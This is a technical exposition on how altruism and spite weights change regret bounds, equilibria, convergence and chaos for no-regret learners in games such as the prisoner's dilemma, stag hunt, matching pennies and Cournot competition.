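Social preferences can change how long it takes to reach a given average regret, because the regret bound is proportional to the range of the payoffs. If material payoffs span a range of width M, each of the other n − 1 players can add up to |r|M to the range of the modified payoff, for a maximum width of M × (1 + |r|(n − 1)). With eleven players and r = 1, the range can be eleven times as wide. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the range, so the worst case takes 121 times as many rounds.

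Altruism can also narrow the payoff range used in the regret bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that this range need only be the largest gap between two actions' payoffs in the same round. In the original prisoner's dilemma, that gap is |2 − 3r| against a cooperator and |1 − 4r| against a defector.

| r | Larger of the two gaps | Rounds until the bound on average modified regret falls to 0.1 |
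|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 425 |
| 0 | 2 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35 |
| 1 | 3 | 312 |

Moderate altruists have low regret here because they are nearly indifferent between the two actions, so a wrong choice loses them little. This is hardly an improvement in learning, since halving all of a selfish player's payoffs would also halve its regret.

Altruists also need more information than selfish players. Multiplicative weights uses the payoff that each action would have earned, so an altruist must know how each of its own actions would have affected the other players' payoffs. In the standard setting that Xu and Zhao describe, players never observe one another's payoffs.

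### Regret in whose payoffs?

Modified regret measures how well a learner pursues its own objective, while material regret measures how much of its own payoff it gave up. The two can differ sharply, as the per-round figures for the prisoner's dilemma show.

| Outcome in every round | Total material payoff | Material regret | Modified regret, r = 0.5 | Modified regret, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
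| Both cooperate | 6 | 2 each | 0.5 each | 0 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 5 | Cooperator 1, defector 0 | 0 | Cooperator 0, defector 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 1 each | 3 each |

Each mutual cooperator gets 3 but could have got 5 by defecting, so its material regret is 2 per round. Its modified regret is 2 − 3r while r is below 2/3, and zero from there on. Mutual defectors have no material regret. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) calls the sum of both players' regrets social regret. Measured in material payoffs, this sum is 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 when only one player cooperates, and 0 for mutual defection. The corresponding total payoffs are 6, 5 and 2, so the outcome with the least regret also has the lowest total payoff.

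If two agents were trained with r = 1, their regret computed from the game's original scores would be 2 per round, compared with 0 for a selfish pair, even though each agent would score 3 instead of 1. Regret computed from the modified payoffs would be 0 for both pairs, so we couldn't tell from either measure that the altruists are better off.

A simple inequality connects the two kinds of regret. If a player has no modified regret, then for every fixed action it could have played instead,

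own material gain from the switch ≤ r × (the others' material loss from the switch).

An altruist's material regret is thus at most r times the payoff the others would have lost had it chosen its most profitable alternative. When both players cooperate, a player who defected would gain 2 and the other would lose 3, so 2 ≤ 3r, which gives the familiar threshold of 2/3. By the same inequality, a spiteful player gives up at most |r| of its own payoff for each unit it denies the others.

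In the stag hunt from the previous section, regret also fails to distinguish the better equilibrium from the worse one. Both hunting stag (4 each) and both hunting hare (3 each) are equilibria, so neither outcome involves any regret. Modified regret is also zero at both outcomes for any r above −1/4. Regret is positive when the players fail to coordinate. A hunter who goes after stag alone has a material regret of 3 per round, and its partner has a material regret of 1.

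### Regret ignores how others would have replied

All these figures hold the other player's moves fixed, which is a strange assumption when the other player reacts. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* with the example of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet for 100 rounds of the original dilemma. They cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. Constant defection would earn 500 if the partner's moves stayed the same, so each player has a regret of 200. But a player who defected throughout would have faced retaliation from the second round on and earned 5 + 99 = 104. The best strategy against a tit-for-tat partner is to defect only in the last round, which earns 302.

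Liu and colleagues propose a different measure, repeated policy regret, which lets the opponents respond to the alternative strategy. By this measure, the average regret of two tit-for-tat players does vanish. But no learner can keep it low against arbitrary opponents. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T unless there are limits on how strongly strategies depend on the past. Where their algorithms applied, minimizing the new measure led to more cooperation and higher payoffs in games such as the stag hunt. These learners had no concern for one another, so changing the definition of regret can bring some of the same benefits as altruism.

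### Where no-regret learners end up on average

When every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of play (how often each combination of actions has occurred) approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from known odds and privately tells each player its part. The odds are a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing beforehand to one fixed action. According to *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023), the most that any player could gain by such a commitment, measured against the record of play, exactly equals the largest average regret among the players.

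In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player may want to disobey once it hears its instruction. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties are very costly. A mediator flips a coin to decide which player is told to play scissors and which is told to play paper. Following the mediator yields 0 on average. Committing beforehand to rock also yields 0 on average, while committing to scissors yields −2.5 and committing to paper yields −3.5. Neither player can gain by committing beforehand, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player told to play paper knows it will lose and would rather play rock.

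Learners with social preferences minimize modified regret, so their record of play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the modified game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this set contains only mutual defection when r is below 1/4 and only mutual cooperation when r is above 2/3, because one action is dominant in each case. In between, the set is larger. At r = 0.5, two conditions define it:

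- Committing to defection would gain a player 0.5 in rounds where both cooperate and lose it 1 in rounds where it cooperates alone. Each player must therefore be the lone cooperator at least half as often as both cooperate.
- Committing to cooperation would gain a player 1 in rounds where both defect and lose it 0.5 in rounds where it defects alone. Each player must therefore be the lone defector at least twice as often as both defect.

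Mutual cooperation therefore occurs in at most half of all rounds, and mutual defection in at most a fifth. The total material payoff averages between 4.4 and 5.5 per round, whichever no-regret algorithms the players use, compared with 2 for selfish learners. Average regret is zero in both cases, but altruism changes which outcomes are compatible with zero average regret.

The stag hunt does not benefit in this way, because hunting hare in every round remains a coarse correlated equilibrium at every r. The no-regret guarantee also does not single out one coarse correlated equilibrium. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite a theorem by Monnot and Piliouras that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-regret learners converges to it. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that in some games the set of these equilibria even includes play consisting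 only of strictly dominated actions. Congestion games are more favourable, because no-regret play obeys the same worst-case bounds on total cost as equilibrium play.

The averages can also hide play that never settles. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of no-regret rules that includes multiplicative weights, in an idealized version where players adjust continuously. In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where the equilibrium mixes all the actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. Average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than the usual 1/√t for learners that move in discrete rounds.

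Xu and Zhao report that with discrete rounds, multiplicative weights moves away from the mixed equilibrium of such a game instead of circling it. Other combinations of game and algorithm do settle. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) designed a no-regret algorithm whose actual play, not just its average, converges to a Nash equilibrium in monotone games, which include Cournot competition. A low-regret result for altruistic agents is therefore no evidence that their play has become steady.

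### "Altruistic regret" measures something else

One measure puts altruism into the definition of regret itself. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider an artificial agent that has to work with an unfamiliar partner, such as a surgical assistant paired with a surgeon whose experience and preferences it doesn't know. The agent's altruistic regret is

Σ [partner's benchmark payoff − partner's actual payoff],

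summed over the rounds. To find the benchmark, take the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other, and among these choose the one that pays the partner least. The agent's own payoff doesn't appear.

In their example, a fast surgeon and an inexperienced one each choose a fast, balanced or cautious approach. Both being cautious pays 7 each and is the benchmark. Both being balanced is also an equilibrium but pays 6, so settling there costs the agent an altruistic regret of 1 per operation. The same calculation for the two games used so far gives mixed results:

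| Outcome in every round | Partner's benchmark | Partner's payoff | Agent's altruistic regret | Agent's material regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: both hunt stag | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: both hunt hare | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dilemma: both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilemma: both cooperate | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Dilemma: agent cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Altruistic regret distinguishes between the two stag-hunt equilibria, while ordinary regret does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and so becomes the benchmark. An agent that defects alongside its partner therefore has no altruistic regret, and one that cooperates while its partner defects has the lowest altruistic regret. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually have low regret for the agent too. That is plausible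 for surgery, but the last row shows that it fails in a social dilemma.

The agent learns from recordings of K past interactions between members of the partner's population. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues assume that these members are consistent, meaning each keeps its average external regret small whoever it plays with. They also assume that the members are compatible, meaning any two of them together do nearly as well as they would at one of the efficient equilibria described above. Both properties need hold only approximately and with high probability.

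Without compatibility, no amount of data is enough to guarantee low altruistic regret. The proof uses two games in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's action. The agent can give its partner 4 or 2, but which action gives 4 differs between the games. Since partners' actions don't affect their own payoffs, their behaviour needn't reveal which game it is. The agent has to guess, and its expected altruistic regret is 1 per round.

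Without consistency, members of the population might begin with a secret handshake of k steps and permanently refuse to cooperate with anyone who makes a single mistake in it. With eleven actions and a five-step handshake, there are 10,000 possible codes. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the lower bound on expected altruistic regret stays at about 0.17 per remaining round until the agent has roughly 10,000 recordings. Each extra step in the handshake multiplies that number of recordings by ten.

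When both assumptions hold, the agent can imitate the population for a short time and then stop. It plays like a typical member for the first T′ rounds, then commits to a fixed mixture of actions based on what happened in those rounds. A consistent partner will respond nearly optimally to the mixture. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, an earlier version of the work, prove that its best response pays it at least as much on average as it was getting during the imitation. In the 2025 version, average altruistic regret is at most a few small terms from the two assumptions plus

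min {1, N^(2(T′+1)) × T′ × log K / K}.

The amount of data needed now grows exponentially with the length of the imitation, T′, instead of the length of the whole interaction. This can reduce the amount enormously, but it may still be very large. With three actions and three rounds of imitation, ten million recordings bring this term down to about 0.03. With ten rounds, the agent would need about nine trillion recordings before the bound fell below 1 and guaranteed anything. Any method can reduce the data needed only so far, because a consistent and compatible population may still use a handshake that lasts for a small fraction of the interaction. The number of recordings the agent needs then grows exponentially with the length of that handshake.

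Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, propose the same measure for AI assistants that work with one person for weeks, and suggest that imitating people may be the wrong training objective for them. All three papers study how much a helper must observe before it can serve a partner who already knows how to cooperate with others. The partners are self-interested, and only the helper is judged by someone else's payoff. The bounds don't compare altruistic populations with selfish ones, so they give no reason to expect a group of learners to have less regret, or settle more reliably, if they all cared about one another.

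## Which games do social preferences change at all?

No-regret guarantees hold at every altruism weight r, so altruism and spite can affect where play ends up, or whether it settles, only by changing the game. When a player switches action, its modified payoff changes by

change in its own payoff + r × (change in the others' payoffs).

If a player's choices never affect anyone else, the second term is zero and r makes no difference. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether players tend to gain together or at one another's expense.

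### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

Let A be the table of the row player's material payoffs and B the table of the column player's. Their average, C = (A + B)/2, is the common-interest part of the game. Half their difference, Z = (A − B)/2, is the zero-sum part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player receives C + Z and the column player C − Z. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, use this well-known split to study selfish learners. They don't consider altruism, but its effect follows by substitution:

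row's modified payoff = A + rB = (1 + r)C + (1 − r)Z

column's modified payoff = B + rA = (1 + r)C − (1 − r)Z

Altruism strengthens the common part and weakens the conflict, while spite does the reverse.

| r | Common part multiplied by | Conflict multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

With n players, the common part is the average payoff, which is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the rest is multiplied by 1 − r. The same r therefore changes the common part more in a larger group. At r = 0.1, the common part grows by 10% with two players and doubles with eleven.

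In the opening prisoner's dilemma, the conflict part favours defection by 2.5 whatever the other player does. The common part favours cooperation by 0.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector. Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 0.5(1 + r) exceeds 2.5(1 − r), and to a defector when 1.5(1 + r) exceeds 2.5(1 − r). These conditions give the earlier thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4. In every symmetric game with two actions, the conflict part likewise favours one action by a fixed amount, so it can push players towards a bad outcome but can't make them cycle through actions in response to each other.

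At r = −1, only the conflict remains. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz that reaches the same case without spiteful motives. Selection in their model depends on how a strategy does against the opponents it actually meets, so a player's success is its own payoff minus its opponent's.

### Games where only the speed changes

In a zero-sum game, C is zero and altruism multiplies every payoff by 1 − r. For any r below 1, this doesn't change the best replies or equilibria.

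Take matching pennies, with a stake of 1 and the row player winning if the coins match. Let x and y be the row and column players' probabilities of playing heads. If the players use multiplicative weights and adjust continuously, the probabilities change at these rates:

rate of change of x = 2(1 − r) × x(1 − x) × (2y − 1)

rate of change of y = −2(1 − r) × y(1 − y) × (2x − 1)

The quantity x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along any path, so play follows a closed loop that depends on the starting point but not on r. A small loop around the equilibrium takes 2π/(1 − r) units of time, which is about 4 units at r = −0.5, 6 for selfish players, 13 at r = 0.5 and 63 at r = 0.9. An experimenter who watched for only a few units might conclude that the players with r = 0.9 had settled. At r = 1, play stands still because the total payoff is zero everywhere, so players have no reason to move or to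 return after a disturbance.

Apt and Schäfer point out that their form of altruism leaves matching pennies unchanged, including the speed of learning, because it only adds a share of the players' total payoff, which is always zero in this game. For learners that update in discrete rounds, the factor 1 − r also changes the size of each step, which can affect whether they converge.

In a common-interest game, Z is zero and altruism multiplies every payoff by 1 + r. Suppose two players each get 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 0 otherwise. For every r above −1, going left is the better choice when the other player goes left with probability above 1/3. Altruism therefore doesn't help players avoid the inferior equilibrium, where both go right. It did help in the stag hunt because that game has a conflict part, which favours hare by 1.5 and which altruism shrinks. As r rises from 0 to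 1, that advantage disappears, and the probability of the other player hunting stag needed to make stag the better choice falls from 0.75 to 0.375, which is the threshold in the common part alone.

Social preferences can also leave equilibria unchanged in games that are neither zero-sum nor purely cooperative. *Stable Nash equilibria of medium access games under symmetric, socially altruistic behavior* (2010) studies players who share a communication channel. At certain equilibria, a little more throughput would be worth exactly its price to each player. Small changes in others' throughput then make no first-order difference to an altruist, so the equilibrium doesn't move. The degree of altruism can still change the equilibrium's dynamic stability, and so can affect learning.

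### Games that mix the two

Suppose matching pennies came with a bonus of 1 for each player when both choose heads:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Selfish players still cycle. From heads–heads, the column player switches to tails and the row player follows, then the column player switches back to heads and the row player follows again. Altruism can stop this cycle at heads–heads, where the column player gets 2r from staying and 1 − r from switching. When r is above 1/3, the column player stays, and one-at-a-time improvement ends at heads–heads from every starting point.

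The total payoff is then 2. In the selfish game, it averages 0.53 over each continuous-time cycle, with 0.2 going to the row player and 0.33 to the column player. Altruism makes play settle at a point that resists disturbance, and it nearly quadruples the total. But the column player now receives nothing, so its material payoff was higher in the cycle.

Cheung and Tao's results give a more general measure of the balance between common interest and conflict. Their analysis tracks the volume of a small cloud of starting points in the space of the players' accumulated scores. If the volume grows exponentially, runs that begin almost identically move apart exponentially, and learning is chaotic. Under multiplicative weights with discrete rounds, the conflict part of the game expands the cloud and the common-interest part contracts it. The two effects add, and each scales with the square of that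 part's payoffs. Altruism should therefore multiply the expansion by (1 − r)² and the contraction by (1 + r)².

One of Cheung and Tao's examples is a selfish game with three actions per player:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 4, 4 | 12, −4 | −6, 10 |
| Action b | −8, 8 | 0, 0 | 12, −4 |
| Action c | 14, −2 | −8, 8 | 4, 4 |

The conflict here resembles rock-paper-scissors. Apart from terms that don't affect the volume, the common part is exactly a quarter of the conflict part. The cloud expands at a rate proportional to (1 − r)² − (1 + r)²/16, which is 0.94 for selfish players, 2.23 at r = −0.5 and 0.11 at r = 0.5. The rate is zero at r = 0.6 and negative above that, where the cloud contracts.

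Checking best replies in the same game gives the same threshold, r = 0.6. Below it, there is no equilibrium without randomization. Above it, there are two, with payoffs of 14 and −2 in one and 12 and −4 in the other. So altruism replaces chaotic play with two lopsided outcomes, and the second has a lower total payoff.

For the volume test, Cheung and Tao prove chaos only when steps are small enough and while every action keeps some minimum probability. A shrinking cloud doesn't prove that play settles. The result also depends on the learning rule. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which extrapolates from the last change in payoffs, reverses the signs, so the common part expands the cloud and the conflict contracts it. More altruism therefore moves this game towards chaos for optimistic learners.

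### What full altruism guarantees

At r = 1, every player's objective is the total payoff. Any switch that improves one player's objective raises the total by the same amount, so the total is an exact potential, one that matches the size of each improvement as well as its direction. *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications* (2024) proves this for one class of games with "locally altruistic" players and concludes that the outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. The argument works for any game with any number of players. In a finite game, players who improve one at a time must therefore eventually stop.

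However, they may stop at an inferior outcome. Full altruists who both hunt hare are stuck there, because both must switch to reach the best total and the first switch lowers the total. The potential loss has no limit. If going left together gave each player 100, going right together gave each 1 and mismatches gave both 0, full altruists could still get stuck at 1 each.

The guarantee also holds only when players move one at a time. If one player hunts stag and the other hare, and both choose their best reply simultaneously each round, they swap actions every round, forever.

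Players who randomize can still end up with inferior outcomes. *Altruistic Duality in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cheon, 2003) models a large population whose members weigh their own payoff against their opponent's. Cheon proves that the average payoff at a fully mixed equilibrium levels off exactly where the two weights are equal (r = 1). This point is a maximum in both of his examples. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1.125 when three-quarters of the population cooperates, compared with 1 when everyone does, because a lone defector gains more than its partner loses. But Cheon notes that the point could be a minimum in other games.

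### Equal weights preserve an exact potential

Between selfishness and full altruism, exact potentials survive as long as everyone has the same r. The reason is an identity that Milchtaich, in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, uses to define the modified game:

own payoff + r × (sum of the others' payoffs) = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × total payoff.

Let F be an exact potential of the selfish game and f the total payoff. When a player switches, its own payoff changes by as much as F does, so its modified payoff changes by as much as (1 − r)F + r f. That sum is therefore an exact potential of the modified game, for spite as well as altruism. The prisoner's dilemma shows how the potential changes:

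| | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish potential F | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total payoff f | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Potential at r = −0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Potential at r = 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Potential at r = 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

As r rises, the highest point moves from mutual defection to one-sided cooperation and then to mutual cooperation. Players who make improvements one at a time cannot cycle at any value of r. This proof fails when the weights are unequal, although *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) finds an exact potential for linear congestion games in which each player has its own weight.

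The proof also fails if the selfish potential matches only the direction of each improvement, not its size. Suppose the players of the original dilemma add a side bet. The column player pays the row player 0.9 if their actions match and receives 0.9 if they differ.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3.9, 2.1 | −0.9, 5.9 |
| Row defects | 4.1, 0.9 | 1.9, 0.1 |

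Selfish players settle quickly, because defection is dominant for the row player and the column player's best reply is then to cooperate. Yet moderate altruism unsettles them:

| r | Where one-at-a-time improvement leads | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | Row defects, column cooperates | 4.1, 0.9 |
| 0.17 to 0.48 | An endless cycle through all four outcomes | – |
| 0.48 to 0.79 | Row cooperates, column defects | −0.9, 5.9 |
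| 0.79 to 1 | Both cooperate | 3.9, 2.1 |

At r = 0.3, the row player wants to match the column player's action, while the column player wants to do the opposite of what the row player does. Altruism has weakened both the side bet and the row player's reason to defect, but the reason to defect has weakened more.

Apt and Schäfer prove that every finite potential game has a finite selfishness level, even if the potential matches only the direction of each player's payoff changes. In such games, some r below 1 always makes an outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. This happens at r = 0.79 in the side-bet game, but the route there can pass through a cycle.

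Games without a potential may have no such r. In another of Apt and Schäfer's examples, players of matching pennies can also stand their coins on edge, and both lose 1 if either does. If both choose the edge, neither can gain by switching alone. The four outcomes without an edge have a higher total payoff, but at any r below 1, the losing player in each can gain by switching between heads and tails.

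### Measuring how close a game is to a potential game

Most games have no exact potential, but some come close. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure the distance by listing how much a player gains from every possible single switch. They divide the list into a part that comes from a potential and a "harmonic" part that makes players circulate, as in matching pennies. Potentialness is

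size of the potential part / (size of the potential part + size of the harmonic part).

The value is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.94 for a version of battle of the sexes (where two people want to meet but prefer different places), and 0 for matching pennies.

Bichler and colleagues tested potentialness on randomly generated games, a million for each combination of player and action counts. The learners used a form of multiplicative weights with steps that shrank over time, and they had 2,000 rounds to get extremely close to an equilibrium. Games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, while those above 0.6 mostly did. The relationship held even among games known to have a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse. But it is only a tendency, since games with similar potentialness differed widely in how many starting points led to equilibrium.

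These experiments involved only selfish players, but the identity from the previous subsection shows how r changes the measure. The modified payoff is (1 − r) times a player's own payoff plus r times the total, and the total contributes nothing to the harmonic part. Social preferences therefore multiply the harmonic part by 1 − r in every game, so altruism shrinks it and spite enlarges it.

The effect on potentialness is less predictable, because r changes the potential part too:

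| | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with a shared bonus | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a side bet | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

In the first game, the selfish potential and the total payoff are mostly aligned, and potentialness rises steadily as altruism increases. In the second they conflict, as they do in any social dilemma. Potentialness falls at first because mild altruism cancels part of the selfish potential before the total payoff dominates. These values fit the experiments fairly well. In both games, learning cycles at r = 0.3, when potentialness is about 0.4 or less, and settles at r = 0.8, when it is well above 0.6.

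Potentialness can't show how strongly a game will respond to altruism, because it doesn't depend on what Bichler and colleagues call the non-strategic part of the payoffs. This is the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what others do. For example, if each player in the original dilemma receives an extra 10 whenever the other cooperates, potentialness stays the same and selfish players learn exactly as before, because their own actions don't affect their bonus. But altruists value the extra 10 that their cooperation gives the other player, so the r needed for stable mutual cooperation drops from 2/3 to 2/13.

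### When does a change in r matter?

A small change in r often has no effect on where play settles, because it doesn't reverse any player's preference between two actions. A preference graph shows this with a point for each joint choice and an arrow for each switch that would benefit the player making it. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) study how much can be predicted from these arrows about a family of no-regret rules that includes multiplicative weights in continuous time.

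They prove that if a region of play is stable and attracts nearby play, no arrow leads out of the joint choices it contains. The converse also holds when the region is a subgame, which restricts each player to some of its actions. A strict equilibrium is the smallest kind of subgame with no arrow leading out.

Since r only enters through the size of payoffs, an arrow can reverse at just one value:

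r = −(change in own payoff) / (change in the others' payoffs).

A two-player game with two actions each has four arrows, so raising r can create or destroy strict equilibria at no more than four values of r. With three actions each, the limit is eighteen. In the side-bet game, the whole table of outcomes follows from the arrows that reverse at r = 0.17, 0.48 and 0.79.

But altruism can affect learning without reversing any arrows. In the stag hunt, no arrow reverses at any r above −1/4, yet altruism greatly enlarges the set of starting points that lead to stag. Abbadi and colleagues also construct a three-player game with two actions each in which no arrow leads out of a certain set of outcomes, yet learners who start arbitrarily close to the set drift away. This set isn't a subgame, and its stability depends on the size of the payoffs. Altruism could therefore, in principle, stabilize or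 destabilize such a set without reversing any preference.

### What happens in random games?

Randomly generated games can show whether the balance between common interest and conflict matters beyond hand-picked examples. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) drew payoffs from a normal distribution and set the correlation between players' payoffs from the same outcome. A correlation of 1 means the players have fully common interests, and for two players −1 means a zero-sum game. The learners kept a score for each action, gradually forgot old payoffs, and chose high-scoring actions more often.

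Learners who forgot quickly or responded weakly to scores converged to a unique fixed point, which was not necessarily near a Nash equilibrium. When learners had long memories, play converged to one of many fixed points if payoffs were positively correlated and became chaotic if they were negatively correlated. Cycles were common near the boundaries. With more players, play was chaotic or had many fixed points under a wider range of conditions.

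In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found that coordination games, which have multiple equilibria, are more common when the players' payoffs are positively correlated. Negative correlation produces more games like matching pennies, in which fast learners cycle or behave chaotically.

Neither study gives its players social preferences. But if two players' payoffs have equal variance and correlation ρ, the correlation between their modified payoffs is

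[ρ(1 + r²) + 2r] / [1 + r² + 2rρ].

With normally distributed payoffs, the modified game is another random game of the same kind, with a new correlation and payoff scale.

| Original correlation | r = −0.3 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −0.97 | −0.69 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | −0.82 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 0 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Setting r = 0.3 raises a correlation of −0.5 to about 0.07, just past the point where many fixed points replace chaos. Learners with long memories should then settle more often, but the equilibrium they reach depends more on where they start.

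Altruism can also change the correlation in a way that favours chaos. Sanders and colleagues report that chaos occurs under a wider range of learning conditions as the correlation rises from −1 to 0. In a strongly competitive game with a correlation of −0.9, altruism of r = 0.3 raises the correlation to −0.69, which widens that range. But altruism also shrinks the typical payoff by about a quarter, which makes learners respond more weakly and works against chaos. The formula for the correlation doesn't show which effect is stronger.

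The correlation between players' payoffs is also a poor guide to how learning behaves in an individual game. Across the four outcomes of the original prisoner's dilemma, that correlation is −0.69. Learning could well be chaotic in a random game with many actions and the same correlation, but selfish players of the dilemma go straight to mutual defection and stay there.

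## Can altruism unsettle learning, and can spite steady it?

When all players are equally altruistic or spiteful, the game keeps an exact potential, so players who improve one at a time still can't cycle. But learners often adjust all at once, each responding to what the others did last, and together they can overshoot. Altruism can make the overshooting worse and spite can dampen it, even in games where altruists would earn more at the equilibrium.

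### Three firms that react at the same time

Suppose three firms compete as in the Cournot example above. They sell the same good at a price equal to a constant minus their total output. Every unit costs the same to make, and the constant exceeds that cost by 10, so the profit on each unit is 10 minus total output. A firm with altruism weight r maximizes its modified payoff by producing

best output = 5 − ((1 + r)/2) × (total output of the other two firms).

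A firm wants to produce less when the other firms produce more. Altruism strengthens this response, because each extra unit the firm produces lowers the price of everything the others sell, and they lose more from this when they sell more.

At the equilibrium, each firm produces 5/(2 + r). If all three produce 0.1 more than this, each sees the others producing 0.2 too much in total and cuts back. Because they all cut back at once, each ends up 0.1 × (1 + r) below the equilibrium. In the next round, each ends up 0.1 × (1 + r)² above it. With n firms, each round multiplies the size of the deviation by (n − 1)(1 + r)/2, so play converges only if (n − 1)(1 + r) is below 2.

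| r | Output per firm at equilibrium | Profit per firm at equilibrium | Size of the deviation after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.1% of the original |
| −0.1 | 2.63 | 5.54 | 35% |
| 0 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 6.80 | 259% |

Selfish firms are exactly on the boundary. If they start at 3 units each, they all produce 2 in the next round, then 3 again, and keep alternating forever. Each firm's profit alternates between 3 and 8, averaging 5.5. Firms with r = −0.1 settle and then earn 5.54 each.

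At r = 0.1 the swings grow until the firms alternate between producing nothing and producing 5 units each. A total output of 15 pushes the price 5 below cost, so each firm loses 25 every second round, or 12.5 per round on average. (This assumes a unit costs at least 5 to make, so that the price doesn't go below zero.) These mild altruists would earn 6.80 each at the equilibrium, but they never reach it.

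The equilibrium is statically stable in all four rows of the table. Firms that produce too much have a reason to produce less, but they cut output too much because each ignores the cuts the others are about to make.

Economists associate the selfish result with Theocharis, who published it around 1960. Puu (2008) explains in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* that three selfish firms neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it, while four or more move away. Puu notes that Palander had made essentially the same argument twenty years before Theocharis. This boundary between stable and unstable play depends on the demand curve, and is at four firms instead of three if a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage.

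Puu also objects to the comparison between small and large markets. A firm whose unit cost never rises can grow without limit, so each firm added to the model is potentially enormous. When Puu gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms increases, the instability goes away.

Spite is much less useful in larger markets. With four firms, best replies converge only if r is below −1/3, and with ten, only if r is below −7/9. With four or more firms, any spite strong enough to make best replies converge also pushes the equilibrium price below cost. Spite can make otherwise unstable play converge and still leave every firm a profit only when there are three firms and r is between −1/2 and 0.

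### The same firms with other learning rules

Best reply is a large step. A gradient learner instead changes its output by a step size s times the slope of its modified payoff, which is

10 − 2 × own output − (1 + r) × others' output.

Jumping straight to the best reply corresponds to a step size of s = 1/2. With three firms, gradient steps converge if s is below 1/(2 + r), which is 0.53 for spiteful firms (r = −0.1), 0.50 for selfish firms (r = 0) and 0.48 for altruistic firms (r = 0.1). Steps with s = 0.1 therefore converge in all three cases.

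Altruists take longer to settle, though. Each round multiplies any deviation shared by all the firms by 1 − s(4 + 2r), and any difference between their outputs by 1 − s(1 − r). With s = 0.1, a difference between firms shrinks to 1% of its original size in 40 rounds at r = −0.1, 44 at r = 0, 49 at r = 0.1 and 459 at r = 0.9. Altruists correct their total output slightly faster than selfish firms do, but they care less about how that output is divided. At r = 1 the differences never disappear, because the firms care only about total profit, which doesn't depend on the division.

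Play also converges at any r between −1 and 1 if the firms take turns choosing best replies, because each firm sees the previous firm's correction before it chooses.

Firms can also use different rules. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies markets that mix best-reply firms with firms that play the Nash equilibrium or predict their rivals correctly. If one of the three firms in the example above always produces the equilibrium output, only the other two react to each other, so the multiplier is (1 + r)/2 and play settles even at r = 0.1. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) reports that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can even widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

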